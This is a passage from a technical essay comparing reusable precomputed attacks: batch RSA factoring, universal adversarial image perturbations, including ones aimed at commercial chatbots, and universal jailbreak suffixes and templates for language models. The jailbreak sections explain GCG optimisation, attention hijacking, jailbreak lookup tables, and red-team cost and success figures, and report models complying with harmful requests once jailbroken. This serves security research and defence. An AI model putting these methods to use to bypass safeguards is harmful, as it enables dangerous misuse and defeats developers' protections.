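In November 2026, two of Google DeepMind's AI agents repeated the attack on the same key. Antipov reports that they needed 391 core-years for a forgery instead of 1,380, mainly because of better code and organization. The run took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores and used software in place of the signing device. Systems that add fixed data (padding) to a message before signing are also vulnerable if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes. But the attack doesn't work if the signing device does the hashing, because the attacker then can't choose the numbers it signs.

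### Factoring RSA keys in bulk

Google DeepMind announced a second result that applies to many victims, on factoring many 1,024-bit RSA keys that each have their own modulus N. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), an article from a Dutch news site, the keys need to share only their length.

Coppersmith's factorization factory shows how this is possible. The number field sieve looks for pairs made up of an ordinary integer and an element of a number field, both with only small factors. In the factory, the attacker picks an integer m that suits numbers of a given length and uses it for every key. Writing N in base m then gives each key its own polynomial. With m = 100, for example, the number 1,234,567 gives

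x³ + 23x² + 45x + 67,

which equals 1,234,567 at x = 100. The integers in the pairs depend on m but not on N. The attacker can therefore search once for pairs with a suitable integer and store them. For each new key, only the number field side remains to be tested. The victims have no parameter in common, so the attacker supplies one.

The practical saving is uncertain. Kleinjung, Bos and Lenstra (2014), in *Mersenne Factorization Factory*, used the same idea and expected to save just over half the work of factoring seventeen numbers of a special form. In theory, larger batches save far more. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Batch NFS*, measured the work of an attack as circuit size multiplied by running time. Processing a huge batch of keys lowers the constant k in the work per key from 1.976 to 1.704. At 1,024 bits, their formula for the batch size, without the o(1) terms, gives about six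 million keys.

DeepMind's method would reduce the cost of each further key by a factor of about 30. WATTBA says this is relative to earlier batch methods. Antipov doesn't say what it is relative to, but adds that the preparation takes about as much work as breaking one key and that nobody has implemented the method. If the factor of 30 is relative to factoring each key separately, and one factorization costs $30 million, each further key would cost about $1 million. Thirty keys would then cost about $60 million, including preparation, instead of $900 million. Each key still takes substantial work, because much of it depends on N. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

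### Two conditions

A shared parameter is dangerous when most of the work of breaking a target depends only on that parameter and an attacker has the resources to do that work once. The table compares the cases by these two conditions, using the 2015 estimates for the longer primes.

| Target | What the targets share | One-time work | Work per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key exchange, 512-bit prime | The prime | 10 core-years | 10 core-minutes |
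| Key exchange, 1,024-bit prime | The prime | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |
| Key exchange, 2,048-bit prime | The prime | 4.5 × 10^16 core-years | About 50,000 core-years |
| Key exchange, 256-bit curve | The curve | 2^171 steps | 2^85 steps |
| Message to forge, 1,024-bit RSA | One victim's key | 1,200 core-years | 180 core-years |
| 1,024-bit RSA key to factor | Only the length | About one factorization | Perhaps 1/30 of a factorization |

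With a shared 2,048-bit prime, one-time work would make each target easy to attack, but that work is infeasible. With a shared elliptic curve, an attacker can reduce the work per target only by increasing the one-time work. For signature forgery, the one-time work is feasible, but each message still takes a good deal of work, and the preparation is useless against anyone else's key.

Attackers' computing power also grows over time, while shared parameters tend to stay in use. The export rules of the 1990s were supposed to leave 512-bit encryption breakable only by the NSA, but by 2015 the Logjam team could break it too. Two-thirds of the VPN servers in the scan still preferred Oakley Group 2 when it was 17 years old. An eavesdropper can also record traffic now and do the precomputation later, so attacking a shared prime has to remain infeasible for as long as the recorded messages matter.

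## One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their universal perturbations for a trained image classifier rather than for a hash function or a prime. Each target in this section is a single image.

### The definition

To a classifier, an image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Write x for this list and k(x) for the label the classifier gives it. A perturbation v is another list of d numbers, and the attacker submits x + v instead of x. The vector v is universal if it meets two conditions:

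1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.
2. For an image x drawn at random from a distribution μ, the probability that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) is at least 1 − δ.

The first condition keeps the change hard to see. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the size of v by its ℓ2 norm, which is its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number.

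The second condition sets the minimum share of images whose labels v must change, which is 80% when δ = 0.2. The share it does change is its fooling rate, which takes the place of r in the formula (P/n + c)/r. The fooling rate includes every change, even the occasional change from a wrong label to the right one.

The distribution μ stands for natural photographs in general. Nobody can list them all, so the attacker works with a sample.

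### Building the vector

The algorithm takes a set X of sample images and builds v up gradually:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x in X. If v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push that changes the label of x + v, and add this push to v.
4. If v is now larger than ξ allows, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit. For the ℓ2 norm this means shortening v, and for the ℓ∞ norm it means cutting back each number that is too large.
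5. After the last image, work out the fooling rate on X. If it is below 1 − δ, go through the images again.

Step 3 is an ordinary adversarial attack on a single image. Finding an exact solution for a neural network is infeasible, so the team used a fast approximate method.

Two-dimensional "images" can show how this works. Suppose image A's label changes once the first coordinate of v reaches 1, B's once the second reaches 2, and C's once the two add up to 4. The length of v is limited to ξ = 2.5. Image A needs a push of (1, 0), and B then needs (0, 2), so v becomes (1, 2). Its coordinates add up to 3, so the smallest push that changes C's label is (0.5, 0.5). This gives (1.5, 2.5), whose length is 2.92. Shortening it to 2.5 gives about (1.29, 2.14), which still works for A and B but no longer for C. More passes would not raise the fooling rate above two thirds, because the coordinates of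 a vector of length 2.5 can add up to at most 3.54.

The algorithm stops at the first vector that is good enough, so the result depends on the order of the images. Five different orders gave five vectors for the same network, all nearly at right angles to one another.

### Six networks, all more than ten years old

The 2016 experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one of 1,000 labels. For each of six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a vector from 10,000 training images, ten per label, and tested it on 50,000 other photographs. In the main test, the vector could change each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each row of the table shows the network they computed the vector for, and each column shows the network they tested it on.

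| Computed for | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | **84.0%** | 45.5% | 47.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| VGG-19 | 58.0% | **77.8%** | 73.5% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 73.1% | **78.3%** | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5% | 39.8% | 39.2% | **78.9%** | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 48.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | **93.3%** | 74.0% |
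| VGG-F | 47.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 71.8% | **93.7%** |

Each vector changed between 78% and 94% of the labels on the network it was computed for. When the vectors were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image, the range was 82% to 90%. The vectors worked almost as well on new photographs as on the 10,000 used to compute them, with a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points.

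The average on the other networks was 52%. Transfer was highest between networks with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. It also depended on direction. The VGG-16 vector changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, while the GoogLeNet vector changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's.

With the vectors added, GoogLeNet gave most images one of a few dominant labels out of the 1,000 possible, although the algorithm that computes the vectors does not require this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

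"Universal adversarial perturbations" also reports an attempted defence, which was to compute ten vectors for VGG-F, add them to half of the training images, and train the network a little further. A newly computed vector then changed 76.2% of the labels instead of 93.7%. When the whole procedure was repeated on the improved network, the rate rose to 80.0%.

### Why one vector works for so many images

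On CaffeNet, a random vector with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changes about 10% of the labels, while a computed vector of the same length changes 85%. The difference comes from the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier switches from one label to another. Let r(x) be the shortest vector that moves image x to this surface. It is perpendicular to the surface where it meets it, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near x.

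To change the label, a random vector has to be about √d times as long as r(x), the perturbation made for a single image. For ImageNet, that length is about 20,000. CaffeNet's input has roughly 155,000 numbers, so √d is about 390 and r(x) must be about 50 long. The universal vector, at about 2,000, is therefore about 40 times as long as r(x) but only a tenth as long as a random vector that changes the label.

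If the boundary faced in unrelated directions near different images, no single vector could do much better than a random one. To compare these directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for many images, scaled each vector to length 1, and made the vectors the columns of a matrix. The singular values of a matrix show how widely its columns spread across directions. They fell much faster for CaffeNet than they do for random columns, so most of the shortest pushes lie near a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions.

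The team then picked a random vector of norm 2,000 from the 100 most important of these dimensions and tried it on images not used to find them. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, which is good evidence that the subspace is real and that new images share it. This is still far below the algorithm's 85%. The 2016 paper attributes the gap to the algorithm choosing the best direction in the subspace instead of a random one.

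A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how much a shared subspace can explain. Suppose the boundary is flat near every image, every r(x) has length 1, and all of them lie in a subspace of m dimensions. They proved that some vector of length at most

√(em)/δ, with e = 2.718…,

then changes the labels of a share 1 − δ of images, if the attacker may either add or subtract it. The length grows with √m instead of √d, which is a great improvement when m is small. For deep networks, though, m is typically larger than the number of labels. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.2, the theorem promises only a vector 260 times as long as r(x), while the real ones are about 40 times as long. They conclude that flat boundaries give only part of the explanation.

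Curved boundaries make it easier for one vector to change the labels of many images. Suppose the classifier gives the same label to everything inside a circle of radius R, and an image lies one unit from the edge. A vector at right angles to the shortest path out reaches the edge after √(2R − 1) units, whereas it would never reach a flat boundary. A 40-unit vector reaches the edge when R is about 800, so even a very slight curve is enough. If the boundary curves around many images along the same direction, one vector in that direction moves them all across, even though their shortest paths out differ.

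The second theorem in the 2017 paper generalizes this. If the boundary has curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared m-dimensional subspace, a random vector from that subspace with length about 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ will probably work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that deep networks have such shared directions and that random vectors drawn from them are effective.

More recent measurements fit this account but don't settle it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around each of 100 small photographs for directions in which the boundary is close. They found 50 perpendicular directions per image, and the distance to the boundary rose only slowly from the first to the last, so adversarial examples are not rare, isolated points. At every point they measured, the boundary curved around the image in some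 directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks it curved away on average, but the theorem requires only some directions in which it curves around the image. Paiton and colleagues searched separately for each image, so their results don't show whether different images share those directions.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve geometry, is that v acts as the picture and the photograph acts as noise. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes vectors that push images towards the label "sea lion" and contain shapes a person can recognize as a sea lion. Adding such a vector to a photograph makes the network's output depend more on the vector than on the photograph. This explanation is compatible with the geometric one, since a strong feature is also a direction that many images share.

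### Fewer images, or none

With only 500 training images, or one for every two labels, the original algorithm produced a vector for GoogLeNet that changed more than 30% of the labels on new photographs. Later methods do much better, mostly by adjusting v for whole batches of images rather than one image at a time. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that vectors computed for AlexNet with the original algorithm had an average fooling rate of 43% across five networks, which dropped to 25% when the training set was cut to 500 images. With the paper's new method, the rate dropped from 64% to 60%.

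Some methods need no photographs. Fast Feature Fool (2017) looks for a vector that makes the units in every layer of the network respond as strongly as possible, which spoils the features that later layers rely on. The table gives fooling rates from Zhang and colleagues' survey, all measured on the network the attacker used to compute the vector.

| Method | Images used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
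| Original algorithm | ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.3% |
| Cos-UAP | ImageNet | 90.5% | 97.4% |
| DF-UAP | Another photo collection | 76.8% | 92.2% |
| Cos-UAP | Artificial jigsaw patterns | 87.6% | 89.5% |
| GD-UAP | None | 71.4% | 63.1% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 56.4% | 47.1% |

An attacker who has the network can therefore do without the data on which its makers trained it.

### Vision-language models

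Recent work focuses on attackers who don't have the network either. Many of these attackers start from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. Many CLIP models are public, and chatbots that accept images often use one to process them.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used 64 public CLIP models to compute a single vector that changes each pixel value by at most 12 on the 255-point scale. They tested it on nine other CLIP models and eight image collections. The average success rate, measured as the relative drop in accuracy, was 75.6% (a fall from 80% to 20% would count as 75%). They then added the same vector to images that four open chatbots had to describe or answer questions about. Scores fell by 4% to 67%, depending on the chatbot and the task.

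A harder task is to make classifiers give every image the same chosen label. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used one CLIP model, a list of label names, and public photographs of other objects to compute a vector for the label "hen". Adding it to images made ImageNet classifiers label 69.7% of them "hen" on average. The rate was lower for two newer designs, 63.4% for ViT and 40.8% for Swin. During the computation, they repeatedly rotated, shifted and partly covered the images so that the vector would not depend on quirks of that CLIP model. Without this step, the success rate was below 12% on the four types of network they checked.

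The limit in these tests was 32, about three times the 2016 value, and volunteers could usually see the pattern. Xu and colleagues also sent commercial chatbots 100 photographs altered with a limit of 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the hen as if it were there in 80% of cases, GPT-4 in 64% and GPT-4o in 54%. These figures include answers that also named the true object. GPT-4o named only the hen in 16% of cases, and in another 24% it described the hen as an unnatural overlay.

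In January 2026, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, allowed any picture as the goal. They computed one vector for each of 100 goal pictures, using public models and 20 training photographs each time. An attempt succeeded if the chatbot's caption for the altered photograph was similar enough to its caption for the goal picture. On new photographs, the success rate was 61.7% for GPT-4o, 56.7% for Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% for a Claude model. The results for GPT-4o show how much the number of training photographs matters:

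| Training photographs | Success on those photographs | Success on new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

A vector computed from only two photographs relies on details that other photographs lack. The same happens when an attacker makes a perturbation for one image and applies it to another. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the best single-image method succeeded on 93.0% of the images its perturbations were made for, but on 3.3% of others.

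Success rates from different papers can be hard to compare. Lu and colleagues also ran the method from Xu's team and measured 17.9% on GPT-4o and 10.9% on Claude, while the original paper reported 54% and 80%. The two papers used different goals, photographs and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of Claude. Newer models have since replaced the commercial models in both papers. These results show that universal vectors also work on models newer than the networks of 2016, but they don't give a reliable success rate for the chatbots of late 2026.

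Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on perturbed images, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Xu and colleagues tested 13 networks with such defences on small photographs. Their vector still succeeded on 15% to 30% of images, compared with an average of about 96% for ordinary networks.

### The two phases

The offline phase computes v, and the online phase adds it to an image. For a typical ImageNet network, that takes about 150,000 additions. Oechslin's rainbow tables needed several million hash computations and thousands of lookups for each password. At one byte per number, v takes up about 150 kilobytes, while the password tables filled two CD-ROMs.

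The one-time computation P is modest. Huang and colleagues report that the fastest version of their method with 16 CLIP models takes 0.3 GPU-days, or about seven hours on one graphics processor. They have also published a collection of ready-made vectors, so P is zero for anyone who downloads them, as it is with Mandiant's tables.

Lu and colleagues added another layer of precomputation. They computed a starting vector from many target images before choosing a specific one. On GPT-4o, 50 rounds of adjustment from this vector gave a success rate of 54.7%, slightly better than the 52.0% from 300 rounds starting at zero.

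Preparation doesn't always save computing. Let s be the work of attacking one image separately. In the 2016 algorithm, each pass over 10,000 sample images makes at most 10,000 such attacks, so the preparation work P is at most 10,000 × s per pass. An attacker with only a few hundred images to alter may well do better to attack each one separately, which also gives a much fainter change and a higher success rate. But a separate attack requires access to the model, or to a good substitute, and some computing time for every new image. Once the attacker has a universal vector, they need neither and can alter pictures as fast as a camera produces them.

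The targets share a trained network and a distribution of images, but neither has to match as exactly as the prime in Logjam. The cross-network table shows that the network can differ, and Huang and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on which photographs they used in the offline phase. The images under attack matter more. The same vector cut accuracy by 98% on one collection and by 57% on another.

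The attacker can't calculate the fooling rate in advance the way Oechslin could calculate a rainbow table's coverage from the number and length of its chains. The theorems about boundaries don't help much, because m and κ also have to be measured on images. The only way to find the rate is to try v on a sample. With 50,000 test photographs, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point, so the estimate holds for more photographs of the same kind, but the attacker has to measure again for any other kind of picture.

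## One jailbreak prompt for many requests

An attacker who wants a chatbot to answer harmful requests can work out a new jailbreak for each request, or search once for a universal jailbreak prompt and reuse it. Someone attacking an image classifier has much the same choice. In this section, a target is one request, and all the requests go to the same model. P is the one-time effort of finding the prompt, measured in computing time or hours of a person's work. Using the prompt on one more request takes almost no effort.

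### Optimizing a suffix

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method by which a computer can find jailbreaks, and researchers still use it as a baseline. GCG adds a suffix to the request, a short string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a language model processes text.)

GCG tries to maximize the probability that the response opens by agreeing to the request, because no simple formula measures whether a response is helpful to a criminal. A response that opens this way often goes on to answer the request. The attacker starts with a meaningless suffix and improves it in steps. At each one, the attacker uses the gradient to estimate roughly how replacing each token would affect the probability, tries a batch of promising replacements, and keeps the best. Computing the gradient requires a full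 copy of the model.

For a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the same objective over n requests. Write s for the suffix, q₁ to qₙ for the requests, and a₁ to aₙ for the openings that agree to them. The attacker looks for the s that minimizes

L(s) = −log Pr(a₁ | q₁, s) − … − log Pr(aₙ | qₙ, s).

Taking logarithms favours suffixes that work reasonably well on every request. Suppose that, for three requests, one suffix has a 90%, 1% and 1% chance of producing an agreeing opening, and another has a 30% chance for each. With natural logarithms, L is 9.3 for the first suffix and 3.6 for the second, so the attacker keeps the second, which has the lower L. An attacker optimizing for the first request alone would keep the first suffix.

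### The cost of covering more requests

An attacker who optimizes one suffix over n requests has to try every candidate suffix on every request. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) note in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that this takes as much computing as n separate runs with one request each.

Figures from Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, agree with this. On three open models, they spent about 64 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor to optimize 300 separate GCG suffixes, or 13 minutes each. Three universal suffixes, each optimized over 25 requests, took about 16 hours, or 5.3 hours each. That is 25 times as long. (The match is closer than one should expect, because the runs stopped early when they made no progress.)

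If a universal suffix succeeds as often as suffixes optimized for single requests, it begins to save work after 25 requests. It may succeed more often. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that GCG seemed to do better when it optimized a suffix on 25 requests than on one, perhaps because a suffix optimized on a single request fits that request's wording too closely. With images, attacks optimized separately for each image usually do better than universal ones.

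The 25 requests came from a standard collection of 520. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested four kinds of universal attack on the next 100 requests, and later on all 495 that they had not used for optimization. The success rates in the two tests differed by at most a few percentage points. An attacker can therefore estimate the success rate from a sample, as with universal perturbations, at least for requests like those in this collection, which are all phrased in much the same way.

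The sample has to come from the attacker's own suffix, however, because success varies widely between suffixes. On the same Llama model, one of the four attacks succeeded on 71 of the 100 requests and another on 3. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also list five published success rates for ordinary GCG on an older Llama model, ranging from 23.7% to 88%.

### How a suffix can drown out the request

A suffix optimized for one request sometimes works on many others by accident. Ben-Tov and colleagues computed 1,200 such suffixes for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

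To find out why, they looked at attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one token to another. The model represents each token by a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens to each token's list. Chat software inserts a few marker tokens between the user's text and the response, and the model computes the first word of the response from the last of these markers.

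The markers were essential. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking the path to the markers consistently stopped the jailbreaks, while blocking the other paths did so only occasionally. They also took 300 pairs of prompts, each with a failed and a successful attack for the same request. Copying the attention results at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

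They then measured how much of the information reaching the last marker comes from the suffix. Let Y be the total that attention adds to the marker's list in some layer, and let Y_S be the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's share is

(Y_S · Y) / (Y · Y),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers and the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request (0, 1), so that Y = (3, 4). The suffix's share is (9 + 12)/25 = 84% and the request's share is 4/25 = 16%.

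The GCG suffixes' share was more than one and a half times that of other text in the same position, including a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It could plausibly explain why one suffix can work for many requests. If the markers carry little information about the request, the request has little influence on whether the response begins with a refusal. Later words of the response can still draw on the request directly.

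Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation is moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter too. It also held among attacks that ended in a refusal, so the larger share can't be a result of the attack succeeding.

### Universality for the price of one run

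Changing the amount of hijacking gives better evidence for this explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to the GCG objective that rewards attention from the suffix to the markers, then optimized each suffix on a single request, with no extra computation. The table shows the average share of other requests on which these suffixes worked.

| Model | Ordinary objective | With the added term | Ratio |
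|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 11.2% | 20.9% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2.1% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 35.1% | 38.6% | 1.1 |

Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared two ways to use the computing time of ten runs. An attacker can optimize one suffix over ten requests together, or make ten suffixes from one request each and keep the best. With the added term, at least one of the ten single-request suffixes beat the jointly optimized one in eight of nine trials. Even with the ordinary objective, this happened in five of nine.

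So summing over many requests to make a suffix universal is often a poor use of computing time. The one-time work can fall from n runs to one, and reuse saves work from the second request onwards. But the success rate is often low. On Llama 3.1, a suffix with the added term still failed on nine out of ten requests on average. An attacker who wants a better suffix has to make several and test them, and P should include that testing too.

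Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested a defence based on this finding. Of the contributions from the user's text to the markers, they reduced the 1% with the highest attention scores to a tenth of their size. On a set of GCG prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama, while scores on two general tests of ability fell by about two percentage points at most. These suffixes were made for the unprotected models, so the experiment shows that the defence makes existing suffixes less effective, but an attacker could optimize new ones with the defence switched on.

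### A lookup table for jailbreaks

The method in *RECAP* (Chugh, 2026) is the closest to a password table. In the offline phase, Chugh ran three automated attacks on 780 harmful requests and stored the results for the 226 on which at least one attack worked. In the online phase, a program finds the stored request most similar to a new one and reuses the suffix that worked on the stored request. If several suffixes worked, the program uses the one from the attack with the best record for that category of harm.

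Chugh tested this on 145 requests, a few of which were already in the database. The times below include getting and grading the responses. PEZ and GBDA are faster but usually weaker ways to optimize a suffix.

| Method | Success rate | Time for 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| New GCG suffix for each request | Not measured | 8 hours |
| 13 ready-made GCG suffixes, tried in turn | 59% | 6.3 minutes |
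| New PEZ suffix for each request | 39% | 7.3 minutes |
| New GBDA suffix for each request | 35% | 7.1 minutes |
| Stored suffix from a similar request (RECAP) | 33% | 4 minutes |

The lookup takes 12 seconds per request, compared with 24 minutes for new GCG suffixes, which makes it 120 times faster. (Elsewhere in the paper, Chugh gives three hours instead of eight for GCG, which would make the lookup about 45 times faster.) It saves less than half the time compared with PEZ and GBDA, and succeeds slightly less often than they do.

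The short list of ready-made suffixes, which is also precomputed, did better than RECAP's database. It took about 32 seconds per successful jailbreak, compared with about 36 for RECAP, and worked on nearly twice as many requests. Searching for a similar request therefore brought no advantage in this test, and an attacker could have tried a few good suffixes on every request instead.

Unlike a password table, a store of jailbreaks doesn't have to be large, because one good suffix works for many requests. But a stored suffix may fail on a request very similar to the one it was made for, and the attacker only finds out by trying it. Chugh expects the success rate to rise as the database grows, but hasn't tested this. Some failures in Chugh's test may also have come from switching models, since Chugh built the database with Llama 3 and ran the test on Vicuna.

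### Expert hours on commercial systems

The companies behind the leading chatbots don't release their models' weights, so attackers can't compute gradients for them. Several companies have also added classifiers, separate programs that watch conversations and block dangerous ones. Universal jailbreaks for these systems often come from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

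A finished jailbreak of this kind is as easy to reuse as a suffix. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Each is a template that a simple program can fill with a new request. For 19 of them, the program also disguises the text with a cipher. None requires a language model to prepare the prompt.

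An attacker therefore mainly needs an expert's time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed ten minutes to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse, and over seven hours for another system released six months later. With the jailbreaks, the systems complied with 98% and 89% of requests, respectively.

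The ten minutes cover only the expert's work in finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours include inventing a new one. The fortyfold increase shows that the older public attack was no longer enough, but it doesn't show that inventing an attack has become forty times harder.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives further examples from the same institute. Finding a jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much each company invests in safeguards for a particular kind of request, and calls time "a pretty rough metric".

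In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with requests for help with cyberattacks and found a jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, even in long tasks where the model uses tools over many turns. The jailbreak took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

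Seven hours spread over 420 requests is one minute per request. The one-time work takes one skilled person a working day, whereas each Logjam precomputation took 89,000 core-hours. The Logjam team could estimate its work in advance from earlier computations, but nobody can predict how long an expert will need to find a jailbreak, or whether a less experienced person would find one.

### Searching by machine

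An attacker can also find a universal jailbreak by using computing power instead of expertise. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the price of doing this for several commercial models in July 2026. Their organization, the nonprofit FAR.AI, gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

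They tested the combinations on 72 requests in each of five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, they first tried each combination on a small sample and used the full set only for those that did well.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by an expert | Average price by random search |
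|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, rising to three in four when an expert chose the building blocks. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic grader missed 24% of the successes that human graders had identified and rarely counted a failure as a success. The prices are for someone who already has the toolkit, so they exclude the work of inventing the building blocks. Bernstein and Lange criticized this kind of omission in cryptography.

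The zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but require far more resources. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK institute's experts found one in six hours.

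OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks, to find weaknesses before attackers do. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports automatic searches that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor, over 100,000 times the computing used to find one of the universal GCG suffixes above. OpenAI was trying to find as many jailbreaks as possible, so this total doesn't show how much computing an attacker would need to find one.

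The security vendor Penligent writes that, according to the system card, the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks of this model for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks that the institute reported. According to the system card, some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and the aim is to make finding them take attackers considerable time and effort.

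### Long tasks

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks because serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of turns with the model. OpenAI argues in the system card that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

Whether the rise is exponential depends on what happens after a refusal, so blocking accounts matters as much as refusing requests. Suppose a jailbreak works on each turn with probability 90% and a task takes 50 turns. If a single refusal ends the attempt, for example because OpenAI closes the account, the chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the attacker needs around 200 attempts. If the attacker can try again after each refusal, 50 turns take about 56 tries, and the number of tries grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

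The same calculation applies to a universal jailbreak that works on 90% of turns. For long tasks the success rate has to be very close to 100%, whereas a rainbow table that misses one password in ten is still very useful.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

How many requests an attacker can spread the initial work over also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. The most common 512-bit prime was still in use ten years after Apache adopted it, but a commercial chatbot's developer can block a jailbreak as soon as someone reports it. If a jailbreak took seven hours to find and stops working after 20 requests, the attacker has spent 21 minutes per request.

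Developers also keep old jailbreaks for testing. OpenAI tried those from earlier rounds on GPT-6 Astra, a later model, to check that they no longer worked. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, and the classifiers add another layer of protection.

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks, should be a good source of data on how much effort attackers need. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains why little of this data becomes public. Researchers must sign non-disclosure agreements to join the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. The companies grade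 the submissions themselves, by criteria that outsiders can't see, and have an incentive to understate the severity of the jailbreaks. Anthropic's channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open, and lets researchers publish once they and the company have agreed on the timing.

These agreements may also keep a jailbreak useful for longer, because a researcher who finds one that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

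## Reuse across copies, fine-tuned versions and other models

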